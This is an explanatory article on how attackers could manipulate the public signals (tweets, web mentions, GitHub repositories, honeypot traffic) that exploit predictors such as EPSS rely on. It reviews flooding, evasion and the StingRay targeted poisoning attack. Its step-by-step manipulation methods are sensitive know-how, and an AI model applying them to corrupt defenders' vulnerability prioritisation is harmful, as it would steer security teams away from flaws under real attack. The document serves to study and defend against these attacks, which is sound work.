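# How attackers can manipulate the public signals that exploit predictors rely on

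## How exploit predictors use public signals, and which ones an attacker can change

An exploit predictor is a statistical model that estimates which known software vulnerabilities attackers will use. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner never intended, such as hand over files or run a stranger's commands. A publicly disclosed flaw normally receives an identifier, such as CVE-2017-1235, from a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, and security people call the catalogued flaw itself "a CVE". An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A proof of concept (PoC) is code published to show that exploitation is possible, whether or not anyone attacks with it.

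Defenders want predictions because they cannot fix every vulnerability and few are known to be exploited. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports that MITRE published 25,068 CVEs in 2022, almost a quarter more than the year before, and that the median company in one large sample fixed only 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. By mid-2024 researchers had recorded exploitation of 13,807 CVEs, about 6% of all those published, and Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* describes that share as steady.

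The traditional way to choose which flaws to fix first is by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each flaw from 0 to 10 by how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is. According to *The EPSS Model*, published by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, a policy in October 2023 of fixing everything rated 7 or higher would have covered 80,024 of 139,473 rated CVEs. Sensors detected attacks on 3,166 of those over the next 30 days, so about 96% of the fixes would have gone to flaws with no detected attacks in that period.

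### What goes into EPSS

The best-known predictor is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free daily estimate of the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. The company Empirical Security computes the scores, and FIRST publishes them. According to Empirical Security's *Research*, more than 100 vendors use the models, including Microsoft and Amazon in their own security products. One altered score can therefore affect many products.

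Exploit predictors are trained on past CVEs. Each CVE has features, which are measured properties such as the number of posts that mention it, and a label, which records whether it was exploited. Training searches for rules that predict the label from the features. EPSS gets its labels from intrusion detectors and honeypots (bait machines) that partner companies run around the world. An attempt counts as exploitation even if it fails or the target never had the flaw.

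Many of the features are public signals, meaning inputs that come from open sources. The fullest published breakdown is the one Jacobs and colleagues gave for version 3, which had 1,477 features:

| Feature group in version 3 | Features | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Published exploit code | 3 | Exploit-DB, GitHub, Metasploit |
| Selected lists of vulnerabilities | 3 | CISA's KEV catalogue, Google Project Zero, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative |
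| Posts on Twitter | 3 | Counts over 7, 30 and 90 days |
| Offensive security tools | 4 | Intrigue, Sn1per, Jaeles, Nuclei |
| References | 17 | Links in the CVE record, and tags on them |
| Key phrases in the description | 147 | CVE record |
| Severity (CVSS) fields | 15 | National Vulnerability Database |
| Type of weakness | 188 | National Vulnerability Database |
| Vendor | 1,096 | National Vulnerability Database |
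| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

Exploit-DB is an archive of exploit code, and Metasploit is a toolkit whose modules let security testers run known attacks. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a US government service that adds ratings and categories to CVE records. KEV is the list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. FIRST sensibly treats KEV as a feature in EPSS rather than as a list of labels, because a listing marks only one past date and the model needs to know on which days attacks took place.

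EPSS grew from 16 features in version 1 (2021), which ran in a spreadsheet, to 1,164 in version 2 (2022). Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* lists the inputs added in version 4 (March 2025), which include web mentions from hundreds of sites, the vulnerabilities that the internet-scanning service Shodan looks for, and reports from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. Version 4 also took severity and product data from the organisations that issue CVEs wherever NVD had not yet supplied its own, and counted malware and detections on individual computers as exploitation.

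EPSS version 5 has been in use since June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it reached 0.633 on data from May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Version 3 had scored 0.779 on a similar scale, but that was for exploitation in December 2022, so the lower later scores are not evidence of a decline. The announcement also mentions a better classifier for published exploit code but doesn't list the model's features.

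Posts on X, formerly Twitter, are almost certainly no longer an input to EPSS, though anyone trying to influence it would naturally think of them first. The EPSS team collected posts that mentioned CVEs from 12 July 2021 until 12 July 2023, when the platform cut off free access. The Cyentia Institute (2023), which then hosted the data, said that paying for access made no sense. Version 3 stayed in service for another twenty months, presumably with its three Twitter counts at zero. The list of changes in version 4 includes the removal of "a handful of sources that stopped updating", which is consistent with dropping X but does not name it. Open discussion still reaches the model through web mentions.

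### One CVE from disclosure to score

Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) is a flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in a vast number of Java programs. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library, disclosed the flaw in December 2021.

A CVE's first features come from its record. EPSS's software searches the description for phrases such as "remote attacker" and "code execution" and sets a yes/no feature for each. The record also lists types of weakness, which depend on the judgement of whoever assigns them. Apache filed Log4Shell under improper input validation, uncontrolled resource consumption and deserialisation of untrusted data, while analysts at NVD chose a different one, injection into an expression language. The worked example *Applied* shows the two entries side by side.

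The other signals accumulate after disclosure. When someone uploads a PoC to GitHub, one feature changes from 0 to 1, and when the Metasploit project adds a module, a second feature does too. EPSS also counts the links to advisories and write-ups that are added to the vulnerability's record. In versions that used Twitter data, each original post raised three running counts by one.

The result is a row of numbers, which EPSS feeds to a set of decision trees. A tree is a chain of yes/no splits (is there a Metasploit module? are there more than ten references?) that ends in a small positive or negative number. Version 3 used 65 trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In the standard form of the method the outputs add up to a total *z*, which a fixed function turns into a probability *p*:

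$$z = b + t_1(x) + t_2(x) + \dots + t_{65}(x), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the CVE's row of features, *b* a constant and *t* the output of each tree. The effect of a change in *z* depends on the CVE's starting score. If a new signal adds 1 to *z*, a CVE at 1% rises to 2.7%, while one at 50% rises to 73%. The amount a signal adds to *z* also varies between CVEs, because a tree may split on one feature only after splitting on another. The same fake repository could therefore raise one CVE's score a lot and leave another's unchanged.

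FIRST publishes a percentile with each probability, which is the share of CVEs with the same or a lower score. GitHub (2024) shows both figures in its advisory database and gives the example of a 90.5% probability at the 95th percentile. Most CVEs have probabilities near zero, where a tiny change can move a CVE past thousands of others in the ranking.

Log4Shell's score under EPSS version 2 rose and fell as public signals changed, according to FIRST's history of the score, which Parla (2024) reviews in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*. The first big jump came when Metasploit gained a module. Later the CVE lost a "Remote" tag, and the score fell by 10 points. When the Metasploit module disappeared from public view, the score fell by more than 30 points, and it recovered about 25 days later when the module came back. During that time, people were still uploading new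 variants of the exploit to GitHub. Jacobs, in *EPSS vs Log4Shell*, warns that such a famous CVE doesn't represent the rest well, and that nobody needed a score to know it was urgent. That is a fair defence of EPSS, but the episode still shows clearly how public signals affect the score, because they changed while the flaw itself did not.

cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613*, a listing of daily scores for an obscure CVE, shows 0.04% on 6 April 2026, 0.09% on 1 May and 0.69% on 15 June. Version 5 of the model was scheduled for release on that last date, so the new model probably caused the latest rise. Analysts have to rule out a model change before attributing a score change to manipulation.

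Attacks do not directly change a CVE's daily score, because EPSS uses exploitation data only in training, according to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One reason is that a score that jumped whenever a partner's sensors detected an attack would reveal data the partner sells. FIRST also found that a model with recent attacks among its features relied on them so heavily that it gave every CVE without a recorded attack a low score. Because the daily score leaves out attack data, a new CVE under attack can score low if it lacks public signals. Parla looked at 57 severe CVEs from 2023 or later that CISA had put on its KEV list, and 42 of them had consistently low scores until the listing.

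### Precision and recall

Suppose a predictor flags 10 CVEs, and attackers go on to exploit 6 of them. Its precision, the share of flagged CVEs that attackers truly exploit, is 60%. Suppose attackers exploit 15 CVEs in all, those 6 included. Its recall, the share of exploited CVEs that it flagged, is 6 out of 15, or 40%. (EPSS's makers call the two efficiency and coverage.)

According to FIRST's figures for October 2023, EPSS flagged 3,735 CVEs at a threshold of 10% probability. Sensors detected attacks on 2,435 of them, a precision of 65.2%. Sensors detected attacks on 3,852 rated CVEs in total, so recall was 63.2%. Severity ratings of 7 and above caught more of the exploited CVEs, 82.2%, but required more than twenty times as much work.

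An attacker could lower the model's precision with decoys, which are vulnerabilities made to look more dangerous than they are. Adding 100 decoys above the threshold would have lowered precision from 65.2% to 63.5%. Hiding exploits lowers recall, but hiding one would have lowered it only from 63.21% to 63.19%. Someone watching the model's overall performance wouldn't notice that change, even though the hidden exploit would matter a great deal to the firms it hit.

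### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can interfere when a model is trained or when it scores a case. In evasion, the attacker changes one case's inputs at scoring time and leaves the trained model unchanged. In *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, Ikar (2024) tried this on EPSS with invented posts and an empty repository for one neglected CVE.

Poisoning means changing a model's training data so that it learns something false. For example, someone could take a known exploit for a flaw in software that hardly anyone runs and fire it at thousands of internet addresses, including honeypots. This would not change current scores, because EPSS ignores fresh attacks when it scores. But the partners' sensors would log the attempts, the CVE would enter the next training set labeled "exploited", and the model would then score similar CVEs slightly higher. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot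 separate researchers' traffic from attackers' in their data, though they believe the researchers' share is small.

Poisoning takes longer than evasion, which can work by the next daily update. EPSS trains on twelve months of history, so an attacker has to plant false data before the model is retrained, and plant enough of it to matter among millions of observations.

### Who controls each signal

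| Signal | Who can add to it | Who can remove from it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and web mentions | Anyone with an account; for web mentions, whoever writes for a site that EPSS reads | The author, the platform or the site's owner | Version 3 counted every original post, with no check on content or bots. For web mentions, EPSS's team picks the sites |
| Repositories | Anyone with a GitHub account | The owner, or GitHub | A classifier sorts them before they reach EPSS |
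| Exploit databases | Anyone can submit; editors decide | The editors | The same editors, who review submissions |
| Advisories and references | The body that issued the CVE, often the vendor; outsiders can publish a page and ask for a link to it | The issuing body | NVD analysts, who tag links by type |
| Severity and weakness fields | The issuing body and NVD | Either, by revising its own entry | Each is a loose check on the other |
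| Attack traffic | Anyone who can reach a sensor | Nobody outside the sensor firms, though an attacker can avoid the sensors | The firms' detection signatures, which recognise an exploit and not a motive |

FIRST describes its daily data collection and scoring as entirely automatic, with manual work only when the team adds a source or updates the model. Data from a source already on the list therefore reaches the score without anyone handling it.

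Suppressing a signal means removing a true one or keeping it from appearing. The withdrawal of the Metasploit module, whatever the reason for it, removed a signal that fed Log4Shell's score. Suppression is most complete when a CVE has no record at all, because EPSS scores only published CVEs. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 identifiers that had appeared in public without a record in the CVE List. Outsiders can seldom delete what others have written, so for most attackers suppression means keeping their own exploits private.

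Faking a signal means adding one that has no factual basis. This takes the least effort when the feature is a yes or no. In version 3, the GitHub feature recorded only whether exploit code existed there, so only the first repository accepted as exploit code could change the score.

Flooding means adding signals in bulk, and it suits features that count things. Version 3's data had a median of 1,308 posts about CVEs per day, so 300 posts about a single CVE would have equalled almost a quarter of a typical day's total. They would not have looked strange, because bots already seem to have written something like half of the posts. When the Cyentia Institute tried to remove automated announcements, the normal daily volume fell to a little over 500. A flood can also cover so many CVEs at once that the count no longer helps separate exploited CVEs from the rest. Once a model trains on that data,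 the flood becomes a poisoning attack.

Researchers use "leverage" to mean the set of features that an attacker can change. Jacobs and colleagues argued in 2023 that EPSS's many separate sources reduce this leverage, and they knew of no manipulation in practice. The feature count supports their argument, since 1,446 of version 3's 1,477 features describe the flaw, its severity or its vendor, and an outsider can do little about those. But the most influential single feature and the most influential family of features both depend on material that outsiders help to write. In the same paper's breakdown of scores, the number of references in the CVE record contributed most on average among single features, and published exploit code contributed most among families.

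FIRST does not release the model, its code or the underlying data, which gives some protection because an attacker has to guess the weights. But the scores are public and change daily, so anyone who plants a signal can check the next day whether it worked.

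## Simulated floods of false posts against a Twitter-based exploit detector

In 2015, Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras of the University of Maryland built an exploit predictor that relied heavily on Twitter, described in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*. They then simulated attackers who flooded it with false posts, to try to measure how much damage an attacker could do through one source. This seems to be the first adversarial analysis of an exploit predictor. Eight years later, Jacobs and colleagues argued that EPSS's many sources limit an attacker's leverage. Octavian Suciu also later helped write the paper on EPSS version 3.

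### The detector and its labels

Sabottke and colleagues collected tweets containing "CVE" from February 2014 to January 2015. They used a Twitter service that sent researchers every new tweet containing a chosen keyword, as long as the matches stayed under 1% of all traffic, so they missed only tweets posted while their own machines were down. The data included 287,717 tweets that named a specific CVE, from about 32,000 users. After excluding CVEs older than the collection, they had 5,865 to study. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, drew more than 25,000 tweets, while the median CVE drew 14.

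The team took its labels from the antivirus company Symantec, whose public descriptions of attack signatures sometimes name the CVE that an attack uses. These descriptions named 77 of the CVEs, or 1.3%. The list is incomplete. Symantec sold no product for Linux, so the "Futex" bug (CVE-2014-3153), a Linux flaw that also affected Android phones, counted as not exploited although observers had detected attempts to exploit it. Some of the alarms counted as false were therefore probably correct. In *Evaluating the Performance of Twitter-based Exploit Detectors*, de Sousa, de Faria and Miani (2020) also searched other antivirus companies' descriptions. Of the 1,338 CVEs from 2015 to 2018 that they could label as exploited, at least 248 were missing from Symantec's descriptions.

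The detector represented each CVE as 67 numbers. Thirty-one were based on words in tweets about it, such as "exploit", "beware" and "patch". Twelve were statistics about the tweets and the accounts that posted them, such as the number of retweets and the average age of the accounts. The other 24 came from outside Twitter, seven from the CVSS severity rating and 17 from vulnerability databases.

To choose the words, the team calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

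$$MI(Y,X)=\sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here *Y* is the label (exploited or not) and *X* is the value of a feature. If a word is equally common in tweets about exploited and unexploited CVEs, the fraction equals 1 everywhere, so its logarithm is 0 and the word doesn't help the detector. The team dropped words that scored below 0.0001, then manually removed some that were tied to famous 2014 flaws and would soon be out of date. Counterintuitively, "0day" was informative about published PoCs but not about real attacks, probably because many users call any new flaw a zero-day, a term that properly means a flaw attacked before its disclosure.

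The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives every feature a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{67}x_{67}+b$$

The detector flags a CVE when *f(x)* is high enough. Training finds the weights that leave the widest gap between exploited and unexploited CVEs, with a penalty for each CVE on the wrong side. Weights can be negative, so some features make the detector less likely to flag a CVE.

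On clean data the detector was much more precise than severity ratings, which did not exceed 9% precision at any threshold, but its recall fell as its precision rose. Almukaynizi (2019), in *Proactive Identification of Cybersecurity Threats Using Online Sources*, used the 2015 work as a benchmark and estimated from its published curves that the detector had 30% precision at 20% recall and 10% precision at 70% recall. Sabottke and colleagues simulated live use by feeding the detector tweets one at a time. Set to 45% precision, it flagged exploits a median of two days before Symantec's first signature. It flagged Heartbleed three hours after the first tweet about it.

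### Three attackers

All three simulated attackers put false tweets into both the training data and the cases to be scored, so each attack combines poisoning and evasion. The attackers differ in what they know and in how good their fake accounts are.

| Attacker | What it knows | What it controls | Precision under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blabbering | Nothing about features or labels | Tweets with random CVE numbers and random security words | Stays above 50%, even with 1 million tweets |
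| Word copycat | All the features and labels | The words in its tweets, and how many tweets each CVE gets | Levels off at about 30% |
| Full copycat | All the features and labels | The same, plus almost all account statistics, such as friends, followers and number of posts | Falls to about 20% after some 300,000 tweets |

The copycats repeatedly pick an exploited CVE and an unexploited one at random and post until tweets about the two contain the same mix of words. In the formula above, this drives the mutual information of each word towards zero. The full copycat also matches the statistics of the accounts. The only things it could not fake in the simulation were Twitter's verified badge and an account's creation date, because changing those would mean hijacking somebody else's account.

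It was realistic to give the attacker full knowledge of the features, because anyone could collect the same tweets, read Symantec's pages and do the same calculations. Keeping the list of features private would therefore have helped the defenders little. Dumitraș argues in *Predicting Vulnerability Exploits With Twitter Analytics* that the simulated damage is also a worst case for companies that do hide their features, labels and settings, and that it indicates how much of their protection depends on secrecy. FIRST gets this kind of protection by not releasing the EPSS model.

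At 50% precision, a security team investigates one false alarm for every correct alert. At 30% it investigates 2.3, and at 20% it investigates four. Dumitraș describes the damage from the first two attackers as limited, which is fair for random noise but seems generous for the word copycat.

The full copycat attack needs 300,000 false tweets, more than all the tweets about CVEs that the team collected in a year. Spread evenly over 5,865 CVEs, that is 51 false tweets each, compared with a median of 14 real ones. Anyone who plotted daily tweet volume would notice a flood of that size, but the simulation doesn't account for this. The blabbering attacker's figure of one million tweets is less well documented than the others, because it appears only in the text and the published curves stop at 400,000.

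A bigger gap is that Sabottke and colleagues report precision under attack but not recall. They chose precision because they wanted a tool that wastes little of its users' time. But an attacker protecting an exploit wants the detector to miss it, and a detector can keep its precision while missing nearly every exploit. If the curves that Almukaynizi read are a guide, a version with more than 50% precision probably caught fewer than a fifth of the exploited CVEs before any attack. The published results therefore show how many extra false alarms a flood causes, but not how many real exploits it hides.

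### Why the damage levels off

Precision stops falling at about 20% because the attackers control only part of the input. The detector's sum splits into a part from Twitter and a part from elsewhere:

$$f(x)=w_T\cdot x_T+w_D\cdot x_D+b$$

Here $x_T$ holds the 43 Twitter features and $x_D$ the other 24. If the full copycat makes $x_T$ look the same for exploited and unexploited CVEs, retraining shrinks the weights $w_T$ towards zero. The result is roughly a detector built without Twitter, plus whatever the account dates and verified badges still add. Sabottke and colleagues included the database features partly for this reason. Even at 20% precision, the poisoned detector was about fifteen times as precise as random guessing, which would be right 1.3% of the time.

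This also explains how a model can adapt to poisoned training data. Training reduces the weight on the signal, so the defender loses only the benefit the signal provided. The result would be worse if the false data reached the detector only after training, when the weights on Twitter features were still large. The 2015 simulation doesn't separate the two cases.

The floor depends on the other 24 features. Several of them count the references in a CVE's database record, and one indicates whether those references include Bugtraq, a public mailing list where researchers announced flaws. The simulation held all 24 fixed, though outsiders write much of the material that such references point to. The Open Sourced Vulnerability Database, which supplied some of the features, is no longer publicly available, so nobody can rebuild the 2015 detector exactly.

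### What the flood cost in 2015

On 16 February 2015 an online shop was selling fake Twitter accounts for $17 per thousand and had about 15,000 in stock. Sabottke and colleagues reasoned that an attacker would keep each account's output low, because heavy posters stood out. Fewer than 1,000 of the 32,000 real users had sent more than 20 tweets about CVEs in the year, and only 75 had sent 200 or more. They therefore allowed each false account 20 to 50 tweets:

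- Accounts: 15 × $17 = $255 for 15,000.
- Tweets at 20 per account: 15,000 × 20 = 300,000.
- Tweets at 50 per account: 15,000 × 50 = 750,000.

At the lower rate, each false tweet cost less than a tenth of a cent. But $255 can't be taken as the price of cutting precision to 20%, because the cheap accounts had few friends and followers, and the authors say a simple check of user profiles could remove them. Such accounts suited the blabbering attacker and the word copycat. The full copycat needs accounts with convincing histories, and the paper doesn't give a price for those. The $255 also excludes the labour of running 15,000 accounts and doesn't account for the chance that Twitter would suspend them, and the prices are more than a decade old.

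### Adding posts and removing them

The simulation assumes that attackers can add tweets but can't delete other people's or stop victims from reporting attacks. If this holds, the true signal stays in the data and attackers can only hide it among false posts.

Whether people can remove evidence by deleting their posts depends partly on how the defender collects them. A system that stores each tweet as it appears keeps it even if the author later deletes it. The 2015 detector worked like that, as did the collection Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) used in *Expected Exploitability*. It held 1.4 million tweets about CVEs from 2014 to 2019, more than 98% of all the public ones by their estimate. De Sousa and colleagues instead searched Twitter for old tweets, which misses deleted tweets and deleted accounts. They found 44,570 from 2015 to 2018, or about 11,000 a year, while the stored stream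 averaged more than 230,000 a year. They suspect that deletions explain the shortfall, but deletions can hardly explain all of it, and some arose because they left out tweets about older CVEs. Still, training a predictor on posts found by searching the past gives every account holder some power to remove evidence.

Even when the collector keeps every post, adding posts can have some of the same effect as removing them. Several of the detector's features were averages, such as the number of links per tweet. If 14 real tweets about a CVE contain two links each, adding 14 tweets without links would lower the average to one. Extra posts full of words that usually go with unexploited CVEs would also lower *f(x)*, because those words have negative weights. Close to half of the exploited CVEs had fewer than 50 tweets, which a single bought account could match without exceeding the simulated limit.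 The 2015 floods targeted the detector's overall precision, so they provide little evidence about an attacker focused on one CVE.

The assumption also leaves out parties other than the attacker, such as Twitter, which could cut off the whole stream as it did to EPSS in 2023.

### The list of trusted users

Sabottke and colleagues proposed a defence: ignore everyone except the users whose tweets had been most informative about real exploits. They scored each user on two shares. One, *p*, is the share of the user's tweets about CVEs that concern exploited ones. The other, *q*, is the share of all the exploited CVEs that the user has mentioned. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are:

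$$H=\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

A bot that tweets once about each of the 5,865 CVEs mentions every exploited one, so its *q* is 100%. But only 1.3% of its tweets are about exploited CVEs (its *p*), so it scores 2.6%. A user who tweets only about Heartbleed, one of the 77 exploited CVEs, has a *p* of 100% and a *q* of 1 in 77, and also scores 2.6%. A user who sends 40 tweets, ten of them about eight different exploited CVEs, scores 14.7%. The trusted list contained the top 20% of users, or 4,335 accounts. That is about 14% of the 32,000 users in the data, so the ranking presumably covered a smaller pool. The best of these accounts included computer repairers who posted about viruses they found on customers' machines, and enthusiasts who passed on security news.

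The team tested the list of trusted users only on clean data, where a detector restricted to those users was about as precise as the unrestricted one. They argue that the list strengthens the detector against weaker attackers, but they did not test it against any of the three simulated attackers.

The argument is good as long as the list stays fixed. Bought accounts that aren't on the list have no effect however often they post, whether the attacker is a blabberer or a full copycat. But a fixed list goes out of date as people leave Twitter or change what they post about, and attackers can get their own accounts onto a list that the defender recalculates. The ranking rewards tweets about CVEs that appear in Symantec's public descriptions, and an account could post about those CVEs after the descriptions are published. An account that mentioned all 77 exploited CVEs and nothing else would score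 100%. The original authors also warn that relying on a small number of accounts makes each one more worth hijacking. A hijacker could also delete the victim's real posts, which would break the rule that attackers can only add posts.

The clean-data test may also overstate how well the list works. The team apparently ranked users by their tweets about exploited CVEs from the same year they used to test the detector. If so, the list contained some information about the test answers. Choosing users by their record in one year and testing the list on the next year's CVEs would have been more demanding.

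The paper claims that the list protects against "low tier" threats, while Dumitraș's later summary says that defending against the strongest attacker would require such a list and that keeping one is feasible with only 4,335 users. Running the full copycat attack against the version with the list would have settled whether it stops the strongest attacker, and the team already had the code and data to do so.

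### False mentions on the dark web

Almukaynizi ran a comparable robustness test on a predictor that used hacker forums and markets instead of Twitter. It drew on more than 120 sites on the dark web, which people reach through encrypted networks such as Tor, and the deep web, which includes invitation-only forums. The model also used each CVE's official description and severity, and whether it had a PoC on Exploit-DB or an advisory from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative. It covered 12,598 CVEs from 2015 and 2016. The labels again came from Symantec's signatures, which existed for about 2.4% of the CVEs.

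Almukaynizi added noise only to the forum and market mentions, assuming that nobody could tamper with Exploit-DB or the Zero Day Initiative because both verify what they publish. In one version of the attack, the false posts were existing discussions with other CVE numbers attached. In the other, each post contained the official description of the CVE it named, so the text matched the number. The noise affected 5%, 10% or 20% of the data and was added either to both the training and test data or to the test data alone.

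The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen exploited CVE above a randomly chosen unexploited one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without noise, the model had an AUC of 0.94.

| Type of false post | Where the noise went | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion moved to another CVE | Training and test data | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
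| Discussion moved to another CVE | Test data only | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Copy of the official description | Training and test data | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Copy of the official description | Test data only | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Noise did more harm when the training data did not include it, as expected from how the 2015 detector's losses levelled off. Believable posts did more harm than careless ones. A post that describes a Google Chrome flaw under the number of a Microsoft Edge flaw contains a mismatch that the model can detect, while a copy of the official text does not.

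Almukaynizi concludes that defenders can counter such noise by adding similar examples to the training data. The table partly supports this, since the lowest score rises from 0.78 to 0.88. This is the only defence in either study that was tested against a simulated attack. But the training and test noise were of the same kind and in the same proportion. If an attacker changes method after the model is trained, the defender again faces noise the model was not trained on, as in the test-only rows.

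The AUC figures also make the model look better than it is because exploited CVEs are rare. Sabottke and colleagues avoided ROC curves for their own detector for this reason. Almukaynizi's clean model found 90% of exploited CVEs while wrongly flagging 13% of the rest. Exploited CVEs made up 1.2% of the data in that experiment, so among 10,000 CVEs the model would have caught 108 of 120 and raised about 1,280 false alarms, a precision of about 8%. At a stricter setting, it had 45% precision and 35% recall. A fall in AUC from 0.94 to 0.78 could mean a much larger relative loss for someone working through the alerts, but the test results don't include precision or recall under attack. They therefore can't be compared with the 2015 results, which include only precision.

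It is also unclear how much the model depended on the forums. Almukaynizi counts only four test CVEs mentioned on the dark or deep web, presumably meaning exploited ones, since 378 CVEs in the whole dataset had such a mention. With so few real mentions of exploited CVEs, the damage must have come mostly from false mentions that raised the scores of unexploited ones. At the highest noise level, roughly 2,500 CVEs had false mentions, more than six times the 378 with real ones. Almukaynizi argues that real attackers couldn't reach such numbers, because many forums check new members, sometimes ask them to show technical skill, and vote down irrelevant posts. That is plausible for closed forums, but less so for open markets where anyone can list a product.

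### What the Twitter features were worth

A flood matters only if the signal it spoils was useful. Later researchers were less impressed by Twitter than the 2015 team had been.

*Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that nobody had compared tweets with the free official summary of each CVE. The researchers collected tweets about 2,712 CVEs from the first five months of 2016 and trained one model on the tweets and another on the summaries, giving both the severity data. The model trained on tweets did no better. They accepted the 2015 finding that poisoning would do modest damage, but concluded that Twitter's benefits did not justify even its ordinary drawbacks, such as waiting for people to post. Their labels came from Exploit-DB, so they were predicting published PoCs, not attacks.

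Bullough and colleagues also found a problem with the 2015 test, in which Sabottke and colleagues split their CVEs at random into training and test halves. The detector could therefore learn from later CVEs and then "predict" earlier ones. When Bullough and colleagues ran an experiment on 38,129 CVEs without Twitter data, a random split gave 74% precision and 65% recall, while training on older CVEs and testing on newer ones gave 47% and 34%. Sabottke and colleagues had defended the random split, saying that with one year of data they couldn't separate the effect of time from that of a small sample. Even so, the precision figures in their attack simulations, including the 20% floor, are probably higher than a detector would achieve in daily use.

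de Sousa and colleagues returned to the original 2014 data and also gathered newer tweets. For real-world exploits, statistics about tweets and accounts were more useful than the words, which fits the extra damage that the full copycat did by faking them. Their best model, trained and tested within 2018, had a precision of 70% and a recall of 55%. Trained on 2017 and tested on 2018, it managed 33% and 17%. They doubt that leaks from the future are the whole explanation. Related CVEs often appear together, such as the six Windows flaws linked to the WannaCry ransomware, and a random split can put some of them in the training data and their near-twins in the test. On either account, a detector of this type goes stale quickly and needs frequent retraining, which gives a poisoner frequent opportunities.

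Suciu and colleagues, including two of the three original authors, later built a model to predict whether anyone would develop a working exploit for a CVE. They trained it on write-ups and the code of published PoCs, and retrained the 2015 design on the same task. When each model caught 60% of the CVEs that later had working exploits, the older one had a precision of 49% and the new one 86%. The team left Twitter features out of the new model because adding them did not improve it, as tweets mostly repeat the write-ups they link to. They say that tweets are more useful for predicting actual attacks, which was the task in 2015. They also left resistance to deliberate manipulation out of the study's scope, although outsiders write many of the write-ups and PoCs that the model uses.

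An attacker trying to manipulate the three post counts in EPSS version 3 would not have needed to copy words or account statistics, because the model used neither. But the attacker would have gained much less than by manipulating the 2015 detector, which took 43 of its 67 features from Twitter.

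## Poisoning a predictor to hide one chosen exploit

The floods that Sabottke and colleagues simulated in 2015 lowered a detector's precision across all CVEs. An attacker with one working exploit wants the detector to miss that CVE without anyone noticing a problem. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues designed an attack for this purpose, called StingRay, and tested it on four systems, including a rebuilt version of the 2015 Twitter detector. StingRay hid the chosen CVE from that detector in only 6% of attempts, compared with a 70% success rate against an image classifier.

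StingRay is a poisoning attack that tries to hide one CVE, the target, by making false posts only about other CVEs. This helps keep the exploit secret, because posts about the target would draw attention to it and raise its post counts. As with any poisoning attack, the attacker must wait for the predictor to be retrained before the attack works.

### Four limits on an attacker

Studies of attacks on machine learning often assume, sometimes without saying so, that the attacker knows everything about the model. To make such assumptions visible, Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

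- **Features:** which of the model's inputs the attacker knows.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning method and its settings.
- **Instances:** which of the training examples, with their labels, the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

A defender can limit what an attacker knows about the features, algorithm and instances by keeping them secret. Limiting the attacker's leverage works even if the attacker knows everything.

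| | Twitter detector tested in 2018 | EPSS |
|---|---|---|
| Features | All known, since they come from tweets and public databases | Partly known. The list for version 3 is public in outline |
| Algorithm | Known | General method known, trained model secret |
| Instances | Known, labels included | Most signals are visible, but the labels come from partners' private sensors |
| Leverage | Twitter features only | Web mentions, repositories and some references |

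An attacker who can't access the real model trains a stand-in on whatever data is available and tests the attack on that. Researchers say the attack transfers if it also works on the real model.

### How the attack works

In the simulation, the attacker has a new exploit for a published CVE. As in 2015, the attacker can't delete other people's tweets or edit the vulnerability databases. The attacker also can't add examples to the training data, because each example is a CVE from the official databases. The attacker can only change the Twitter features of existing CVEs.

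StingRay first picks CVEs that have no known exploit and resemble the target, such as flaws of the same type or in the same product. It prefers CVEs with few tweets, presumably because a small number of false ones changes their features most. The attacker's accounts then post about these CVEs in the words people normally use about the target. Each poisoned CVE takes on only some of the target's features, so none looks very odd by itself, but together they cover enough of the target's vocabulary to affect the predictor.

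The attacker checks every step on the stand-in. StingRay discards any poisoned CVE that would change the prediction too much by itself, because some defences look for training examples with unusual influence. It keeps the rest, retrains the stand-in and looks at whether the target has escaped detection. The cycle continues until the target escapes or the attacker reaches a preset limit on poisoned CVEs. StingRay then measures the collateral damage with a ratio:

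$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\text{performance of the poisoned model}}{\text{performance of the clean model}}$$

A performance drop ratio (PDR) of 1 means no damage. If the ratio is too low, or the stand-in still flags the target, the attacker abandons the attempt. Otherwise the attacker goes ahead and waits for the defender to retrain, which teaches the detector to associate the target's vocabulary with unexploited CVEs.

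The simulated tweets were strings of keywords, which was enough because the detector only counted words. An attacker would have to write believable sentences to fool a detector that read whole sentences, though this is much easier now than it was in 2018.

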